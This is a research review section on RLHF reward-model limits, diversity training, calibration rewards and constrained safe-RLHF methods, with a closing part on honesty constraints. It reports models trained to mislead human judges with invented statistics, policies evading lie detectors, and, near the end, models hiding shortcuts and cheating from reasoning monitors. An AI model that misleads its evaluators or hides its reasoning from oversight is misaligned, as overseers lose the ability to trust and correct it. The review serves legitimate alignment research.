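If a reward model can't distinguish right answers from convincing ones, training may make models more convincing but no more correct. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program.

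| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs judged correct before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests as reward | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's but still made more mistakes in judging them.

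Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The reward models never received the story. The policy received only its beginning, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only that setting and did not repeat the human study.

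The original result is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It is more useful as an accidental experiment on a reward model that can't check the arguments it scores, and so can reward only how convincing they sound. Real reward models are in the same position whenever an answer depends on facts they lack, as with mould and vinegar. Even then, the harm isn't certain. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-story faults while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

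### Many answers where one is right

Kalai and colleagues asked a language model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A diversity measure would give these three answers the highest score, although at most one of them could have been right.

The effect of threshold training on a fact like this depends heavily on whether the training is anchored. Suppose the reference model gives the right birthday 60 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among the 364 other dates. The reward model can't distinguish the right date from the others, so it gives them all the same acceptable score. The formulas for the ideal policies then give these results.

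| Policy | Gives the right date | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 36% |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 60% | 36% |
| Anchored threshold | 60% | 36% |
| QEMPO-KL, both multipliers at 1 | 6% | 0.6% |
| QEMPO | 0.3% | 0.3% |

When all the scores are equal, the anchored methods preserve the reference model's information about the correct date. QEMPO's ideal policy discards it, because the formula doesn't distinguish the correct date from the others. QEMPO-KL loses most of it, because flattening the distribution shifts probability from the likely correct date to the 364 unlikely wrong ones. This can happen without bad labelling or a search for blind spots, as long as the reward model lacks information that the policy has.

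Real training stops well short of these ideal policies, and Pan and colleagues' models kept their MMLU scores. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and the danger is in free text, where far more wrong answers are possible.

Darling multiplies quality by diversity, which could create similar pressure. Suppose seven of eight responses give the right date, one gives a wrong date, and the reward model scores all eight 0.8. Each right response differs from only one of the other seven, so it has a diversity of 1/7 and gets a reward of 0.11. The wrong response differs from all seven and gets 0.8. Training would push the model towards the error. This problem goes away in mathematics, where a checker gives wrong answers a quality of zero. QEMPO also avoids it by rewarding spread only on correct answers.

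Variety is still useful in open-ended work. A request for a character's name has thousands of good answers, and a model that always says Astrid serves its users badly. Dhingra adds that answers to factual tasks can also vary in wording, as long as the meaning stays the same, and that an ambiguous question can have several correct answers. For example, "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two, because the president changed on 20 January. One response that gives both names and the date is better than a policy that alternates between them, because a user who asks once and receives only "Joe Biden" has an incomplete answer.

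Some tension between variety and truth may be unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The theorems don't establish how large this tradeoff is for a particular model, but they give developers who want more breadth a reason to check how much accuracy they lose, especially on questions where extra breadth has no value.

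### Asking the same question twice

Other evidence, most simply another response to the same prompt, can reveal some of what a single response does not. Detectors of the kind described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) can use several responses to assess one of them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model probably has no stable belief if it gives incompatible answers to the same factual question.

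Kalai and colleagues tested a basic version in 2026. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracy and penalty scores.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
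| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for the fourth. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It detects guesses but not lies, because a model that makes the vinegar claim every time will pass whether or not it believes the claim.

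Training can also make a consistency check misleading. Suppose a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and two others 5 per cent each, so that two samples agree 82 per cent of the time. Flattening the distribution with an exponent of 0.5 lowers agreement to 51 per cent, and an answer the model has learned now looks like a guess. Training that narrows the distribution causes the opposite error. A model that splits its guesses 40, 30 and 30 agrees with itself only 34 per cent of the time, but raising those probabilities to the tenth power and rescaling them increases agreement to 81 per cent, so a guess looks like a learned answer. After either kind of training, the check needs to be recalibrated or to use samples from the model before that training.

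### Stated confidence and internal signals

A developer could also ask the model how sure it is and reward accurate replies. The reward has to depend on that statement. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone ignores stated confidence, so a model loses nothing by always claiming to be certain. One alternative it analyses gives an answer with probability p of being right, and stated confidence c, an expected reward of

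((pk + 1) ln(ck + 1) − ck) / ((k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k)

where k is a positive constant. The derivative is zero at c = p, so an accurate report earns the most. But the penalties for misreporting are lopsided. With k = 10 and p = 0.5, claiming 70 per cent confidence costs about 0.017 and claiming 30 per cent costs about 0.026. A model that is unsure of its own p does better to err on the high side, which is why the paper classes this reward as biased towards overconfidence.

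Rewards like this work only where somebody can check the answers. Elsewhere, a learned reward model has to score a confidence statement by how it sounds. A policy could easily fake such a statement, as shown by the invented "80–90% confidence" that He and colleagues' explainer identified as a way to earn reward. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem in their calibration test by measuring the probabilities of answer letters instead of confidence stated in words, and diversity training improved calibration. That result is compatible with the birthday example, because flattening an overconfident distribution over four letters can make the probabilities more accurate, while flattening one over hundreds of possible dates mostly adds errors.

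The remaining source of evidence is the model's internal activity, which is closer to its beliefs than anything it writes. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which internal activations helped to predict whether an answer was right. But a detector that works on one kind of falsehood may not work on another. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads internal activations. They adapted one that had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On their own RLHF-trained models, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that those models were often not lying. A model that has seen only the beginning of a story, or part of a programming problem, may have no belief about the right answer for a probe to detect.

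## The view that safety and honesty need their own constraints

If a quality score is a poor guide to safety, a developer can measure safety separately. Developers usually train a second model to score how harmful a response is, then train the policy to improve quality while keeping the harm score low. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset whose labellers judged helpfulness and harm separately, gives a reason to do this. A reward model trained on its helpfulness judgements produced scores that had no significant correlation with whether a response was safe, so a threshold on those scores would do little to keep unsafe responses out.

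A separate score for harm should expose a blind spot if labellers approved of a bad answer because developers had asked them about something else. It doesn't help if labellers never saw that kind of answer, because a second model trained on the same responses has no better coverage than the first.

### A reward, a cost and a limit

Most later work builds on the method in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the questions also made the labels more consistent, with crowdworkers agreeing 69 per cent of the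 time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, against 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, C. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, its loss is

−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂C(y₂))

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two penalise a positive cost on a safe response and a negative cost on an unsafe one, so zero marks the boundary between them. An ordinary reward score has no such fixed point.

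Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average cost. Training enforces the limit through a multiplier λ, the price of a unit of cost, in a loop:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers.
2. The policy takes a training step towards a higher value of (R − λC) / (1 + λ).
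3. The multiplier moves according to ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ (average cost − limit), where α is a small step size.

Suppose the limit is −3, α is 0.04, λ starts at 1 and the average cost is 2, which is 5 above the limit. λ rises to 1.22 and, if the next batch has the same average cost, to 1.56. Cost then makes up 61 per cent of the training signal, up from half. If the average cost then falls to −8, which is 5 below the limit, λ drops to 1.14 and helpfulness counts for more again.

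This loop can settle only where the average cost equals the limit, or where the cost stays below the limit without a penalty and λ falls to zero. As long as some harmful responses earn extra reward, training favours them until the average cost reaches the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses. One earns a reward of 1, the other earns nothing, and a safety constraint allows the first at most 30 per cent of the time. The best policy gives it exactly 30 per cent of the time. The reference model in the example does the same, but the best policy would not change if the reference model gave that response only 5 per cent of the time. Training would then make the unsafe response six times as common while still satisfying the constraint.

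Dai and colleagues tested the method on a weak model, Alpaca-7B. They trained it for three rounds, adding prompts in the second and third from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers labelled 53 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The adaptive multiplier did better than seven fixed cost weights ranging from 0.01 to 100. In the ideal solution, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would give the same policy, so adapting helps by finding that weight and by changing the course of training along the way.

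The cost model also makes mistakes. It classified 96 per cent of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 85 and 86 per cent in the next two, after the harder prompts were added. Whether a policy meets the limit is therefore measured by a model that mislabels about one response in seven.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

The main objection to an average constraint is that an emphatic refusal of one request can offset a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe.

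Compensation matters even more when training rewards variety. Suppose a cost model assigns a cost of 5 to the dangerous mould answer and −5 to each of the other three. The false answer gets a low cost because a false claim about vinegar harms nobody. All four answers still meet the quality threshold, and the policy spreads probability across them as evenly as the cost constraint allows.

| Constraint on cost | Bleach | Detergent | False | Dangerous |
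|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Average of 0 or less | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Average of −3 or less | 27% | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| Every output 0 or less | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The even spread already has an average cost of −2.5, so a limit of zero changes nothing. A limit of −3 cuts the dangerous answer to 20 per cent, the largest share it permits. Only the per-output constraint removes the dangerous answer, and the false answer then becomes more common because a third of the removed probability goes to it.

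Peng and colleagues found a way to train towards the per-output constraint with ordinary reinforcement learning. Every response has C ≤ 0 exactly when max(C, 0) is zero for every response. Since max(C, 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if every term is zero. The per-output constraint is therefore the same as

E[max(C, 0)] = 0

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) subtracts λ · E[max(C, 0)] from the usual objective. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the two terms are 0 and 5 and the average is 2.5, so the violation shows up. RePO trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. The multiplier λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls, though RePO caps it to keep training under control.

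RePO comes close to a per-output constraint but doesn't reach it, because it caps λ. At λ = 15, the cap for Alpaca-7B, a cost of 0.1 offsets 1.5 points of reward, so a slightly unsafe response can still score well if it is helpful enough.

The RePO paper compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses direct preference optimisation to train for helpfulness and safety in turn. Safe RLHF's cost model scored responses to test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, and GPT-4o evaluated responses to a wider set of prompts.

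| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
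| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both judges rated RePO the safest, and its average reward was slightly higher than the starting model's, while Safe RLHF's was lower. The Alpaca comparison somewhat favors RePO, because Peng and colleagues used the published Safe RLHF model from the first of the three rounds, before the harder prompts were added. The Llama comparison is fairer, since they trained all the models themselves, and RePO's lead there is just as large. They also started training from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make that model any safer, as the theory predicts, whereas RePO kept reducing the number of unsafe responses.

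### Why the two judges disagree

The drop from 90.6 to 51.2 per cent for Safe RLHF may reflect a difference in prompts, because the judges scored responses to different ones. It could also reflect a large blind spot in the cost model, which was used both to train the policy and to evaluate it. The next table gives the share of Alpaca-7B responses that GPT-4o rated safe in each of its five test sets.

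| Test set | Before training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's own test prompts | 48% | 81% | 69% | 94% |
| Malicious instructions | 16% | 66% | 61% | 85% |
| Controversial topics | 20% | 50% | 81% | 68% |
| Requests for hateful text | 20% | 43% | 64% | 67% |
| Physical safety | 16% | 22% | 33% | 49% |

On prompts from the same source, the cost model passed 90.6 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses and GPT-4o passed 81 per cent. That accounts for about 10 of the 39 points, though chance may explain part of this difference because GPT-4o rated only 100 of those responses. The rest comes from the four unfamiliar test sets. General strictness doesn't explain the gap either, because on the familiar prompts GPT-4o passed slightly more of the untrained Alpaca-7B's responses than the cost model did (48 per cent against 44).

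Poor results on unfamiliar prompts have two possible causes. The cost model may score harmful responses as safe, or it may score them correctly while the policy has not learned to avoid them on those prompts. Running the cost model on the responses would show which. Peng and colleagues chose not to, because they thought it might be inaccurate on such different prompts. GPT-4o was also instructed to give higher scores to answers that followed the user's instructions and added helpful information, so some of the "unsafe" answers may only have been unhelpful.

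The physical-safety prompts are the most relevant to an ordinary user. One is a request for a reason to remove plaque by holding soda in the mouth for an hour. Nobody who writes such a prompt means harm, and a model that complies gives the same kind of bad advice as the bleach and vinegar answer. Even RePO failed on about half of these prompts.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) find the opposite fault in the same cost model. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, they say it reacts to words more than to meaning. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith. The researchers also had a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts, then asked human experts to check the responses that their own cost model and Safe RLHF's classified as safe. Their model passed 786 responses, of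 which the experts confirmed 714 as safe, while the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94.

A pass rate of 9 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 91 per cent that Peng and colleagues measured. Pandit and colleagues used different prompts and filled their dataset with jailbreaks and innocent uses of sensitive terms, but the gap is so large that the two groups may also have applied the model differently. Experts judged unsafe 8 of the 94 responses that the stricter cost model accepted and 72 of the 786 that the other accepted, or about 9 per cent in each case. Although the two models disagreed about most responses, those accepted by the stricter one were about as likely to be unsafe.

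### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues attribute the fault partly to the comparisons used to train the cost model. When labellers rank k responses to a prompt, they produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. The comparisons could therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero just because it was less safe than another response.

This argument assumes that each label counts once. The published loss, which *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives in the same form, includes both labels with every comparison, so each label counts k − 1 times. If the safe response with the highest cost had a cost of zero or more, each comparison pushing that cost up would do so with a force of at most one half, while each of the k − 1 copies of its label would push it down with a force of at least one half. So if the rankings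 agree with the labels, the best-fitting scores for safe responses are all below zero. Real cost models can still misclassify safe responses for other reasons, such as sensitivity to keywords.

Their alternative, CS-RLHF, replaces the comparisons with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. It also replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess of the average cost over the limit:

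maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − limit, 0)

A policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty. One that exceeds it by ε loses λε, so it can score higher overall only if its reward is at least λε higher. If rewards span 20 points, a λ of 200 keeps the excess to 0.1 or less. However, Pandit and colleagues do not calculate this range, and they chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the certificate in the method's name may not apply to the models they trained.

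The penalty applies to the average cost, so it still allows compensation. They defend this choice by arguing that enforcing safety for every sample would need a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which leads to "brittle" optimisation. That is a fair description of a penalty that depends on the single worst response, but RePO avoids the problem by averaging the violations, which gives training a smoother signal. A strict per-output constraint has a different weakness, because every false alarm counts. If the cost model wrongly flags the safe lock-picking reply, an average constraint may still allow it, but a per-output constraint forbids it.

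Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. With each tie counted as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59 per cent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness. Its lead over SACPO in harmlessness was only 52 to 48. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison with Safe RLHF does not show which change helped.

### Limits with a safety margin

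Another weakness of an average constraint is that training measures the average on a sample. A model can meet the limit on the prompts that shaped it and miss it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final examination. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The finished model then answers the prompts that it has not seen. It passes if

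average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ limit

where m is the number of reserved prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the earlier model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost on the reserved prompts is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the developer wants 90 per cent confidence. The model passes with 4,000 prompts, because the upper bound is about −0.3, but fails with 100, because the bound rises to about 0.8.

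In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That is reassuring, although a method that failed 9 per cent of the time would still have a 6 per cent chance of no failures in 30 trials. In a single run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

The guarantee covers the average score of a learned cost model on prompts like those in the test. It does not cover single outputs or harm that the cost model overlooks, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that it can weaken if users' prompts change. Their cost model also omits the two label terms that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a limit of 0 no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The test is still useful because it does not depend on how a model was trained, so a developer could also apply it to a model trained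 for variety.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Between an average constraint and a per-output constraint lies a limit on the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, line up the costs of the trained policy's responses from lowest to highest, do the same for the reference model, and compare the two at each position q, from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest. Their method, RAD, requires that

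∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where Q gives the cost at position q, w sets how much each position matters and κ is the required improvement. Because the comparison is with the reference model, adding a constant to all costs makes no difference.

The RAD formula adds up improvements but leaves out any deterioration. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while 95 per cent of the new policy's responses have a cost of −11 and 5 per cent have a cost of 30. With equal weights, the improvement is 10.45, which meets the threshold (κ) of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. The average cost is −8.95, which would fail an average limit of −10. RAD with equal weights is therefore looser than an average constraint. Chittepu and colleagues note that deterioration typically disappears as training converges, but the constraint does not guarantee this. The policy would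 fail if all the weight were on the worst 5 per cent of responses (a measure called CVaR), since none of those costs have improved.

Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with this. The cost model classified 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92 per cent of RAD's with equal weights and 97 per cent with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF but fewer unsafe responses, so it traded some surplus harmlessness in safe answers for improvement in the bad ones. The reward model also scored it as less helpful.

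The differences were smaller when an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the responses. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 29 per cent of comparisons and lost in 25 per cent, a gap within the variation between runs. A version whose weights rise gradually towards the worst responses did better, winning 30 per cent and losing 21 per cent. Giving more weight to the worst responses probably helps, but by less than the cost model's scores suggest.

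### Getting the multiplier to settle

The methods that adjust a multiplier during training share a practical problem. The policy responds to the multiplier and the multiplier to the policy, so each is always reacting to where the other has just been. Li and colleagues show the effect in the simplest case, with two numbers x and y whose solution is at zero:

x_new = x + a·y and y_new = y − a·x

Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²). If a is 0.1, the distance grows by only half a per cent per step, but after 500 steps of circling the solution, the pair is 12 times as far away as when it started. The average of all the positions can still be close to the solution, but that is of little use to a developer, who deploys the last model rather than an average of them all.

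Their remedy is to anticipate the next change in the violation by updating the multiplier with 2g − g_previous instead of the current violation g. If the average cost was 5 above the limit in the last batch and is 3 above it now, the update uses 1 rather than 3, because the violation is already shrinking. Li and colleagues prove that with such corrections to both the multiplier and the policy, the final policy approaches the ideal one at a steady rate. For a real neural network, they prove that the final policy comes within a distance of the ideal that depends on the errors in each step.

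The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. In the experiment with Alpaca-7B, the method met the safety limit and ended with better reward and safety scores than the standard updates. The experiment deliberately used steps large enough to make the standard updates unstable, with a multiplier step of 0.5 compared with the 0.01 to 0.04 used by Dai and colleagues. Because the final scores came from the same models that had guided training, the result shows that training is more stable but not that an independent judge would find the outputs safer.

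Stability also matters because the method has spread. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reuses the multiplier update from Safe RLHF for models that handle both images and text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

### Choosing limits, and limits that collide

Developers mostly choose cost limits by hand. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. In the RAD experiments, Chittepu and colleagues noticed that the reference model's average cost was about 0 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. These limits do not translate directly into a share of unsafe responses, but results from Peng and colleagues allow a rough estimate. A model with an average cost of 4.1 was unsafe 46 per cent of the time, and one with an average of −6.9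 was unsafe 23 per cent of the time. On that basis, limiting the average cost to 0 would allow more than a third of responses to be unsafe.

Real runs do not always use up this allowance. The first-round Safe RLHF model had a cost limit of 0, but its average cost on the test prompts was −12.5. The argument that a policy will use its whole allowance describes the end point of training, and a run may stop well before then.

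With more than one constraint, each has its own limit and multiplier, and the policy maximises a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. Suppose a developer limits both danger and unhelpfulness, and the policy has only two possible replies to a risky question. A full answer has a danger cost of 1 and an unhelpfulness cost of −1, while a refusal has a danger cost of −1 and an unhelpfulness cost of 1. If both average limits are −0.5, the policy must give the full answer at most 25 per cent of the time to meet the danger limit and at least 75 per cent of the time to meet the unhelpfulness limit. No policy can meet both, so at least one multiplier keeps rising and training never settles.

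If both limits are 0, a policy can satisfy them on average by giving each reply half the time, even though every output breaks one of them. A policy trained for entropy would tend toward exactly this solution. Per-output constraints would reveal the conflict, because neither reply is acceptable. To resolve it, the policy must be able to write a third kind of response, such as an answer that gives the useful information and leaves out the dangerous part.

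When constraints are correlated, one can become redundant. If nearly every response that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, the looser limit has little effect and its multiplier falls towards zero. Correlation also shifts the best value for each limit, as Moskovitz and colleagues found with their proxy points, so tuning the limits separately can set all of them wrongly.

The errors of a reward model and a cost model can also be correlated. Suppose each model accepts 10 per cent of bad responses. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of bad responses get past both, but if their errors are identical, 10 per cent do. Dai and colleagues trained both models from LLaMA-7B on the same questions and answers, so errors caused by gaps in that data are likely to overlap.

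### What an honesty constraint could measure

None of these cost models would stop the claim that mould killed with vinegar never comes back. The 14 categories of harm include misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but not about most other subjects. A fifteenth category for falsehood would help only where labellers can recognise falsehoods, and it would measure truthfulness rather than honesty. Honesty depends on what the model believes, which the text of an answer does not reveal, so an honesty constraint needs some other measurement.

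One possible honesty constraint follows from the working definition of belief that Ren and colleagues used for their MASK benchmark. A developer could ask a question neutrally, ask it again with some pressure to please the user, and penalize the policy when the second answer contradicts the first. The policy could reduce the penalty by resisting the pressure, or by giving the pleasing answer to the neutral question too. Taking the neutral answer from a frozen copy of the model would stop the second method from working, but the copy's answers would go out of date as the policy learned new facts.

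Stated confidence could also have its own constraint where the answers can be checked, but if the constraint applies only to the average, overconfidence on some topics can offset underconfidence on others here too. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time on every topic, but states 90 per cent confidence on half of them and 50 per cent on the rest. Its average confidence matches its average accuracy, although it misstates its confidence on every topic. The constraint would have to apply to each level of confidence separately.

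A third possibility is a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used one in the labelling step of preference training and found that the policy could either become honest or learn to evade the detector. With GRPO, which lets the policy explore, some policies evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85 per cent of the time. GRPO produced honest policies if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed responses, deception stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detector accuracy. Threshold training for variety encourages exploration and often weakens the KL penalty, so adding an honesty constraint to it could produce evasion, even where the same constraint would produce honesty in a more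 conservative method.

A model's written reasoning seems an obvious place to look for dishonesty, since it often includes what the model is about to do, but penalising what appears there can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

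This was a single accident, but Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had seen the same pattern in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they put strong pressure on a model not to reason openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. The experiment concerned cheating rather than lying, but whenever a penalty depends on what a model discloses, the model can avoid it by disclosing less. A cost model that scored reasoning for signs of dishonesty would create the same incentive. The average cost would fall and the constraint would appear to hold, but the developer would lose a source of evidence about what the model was doing.

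Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to reverse that incentive in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report, or confession, on whether it followed its instructions in letter and in spirit. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and the confession can't change the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. GPT-5-Thinking, trained this way, often confessed to lies and omissions in its main answers, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

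The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. That is plausible when the grader can see what the model did, such as tampering with a test, but less plausible when the model makes a factual claim that the grader cannot check. A model that has come to represent the claim about vinegar as true has no lie to confess, and one that represents it as false could repeat it in the confession and convince the grader again.
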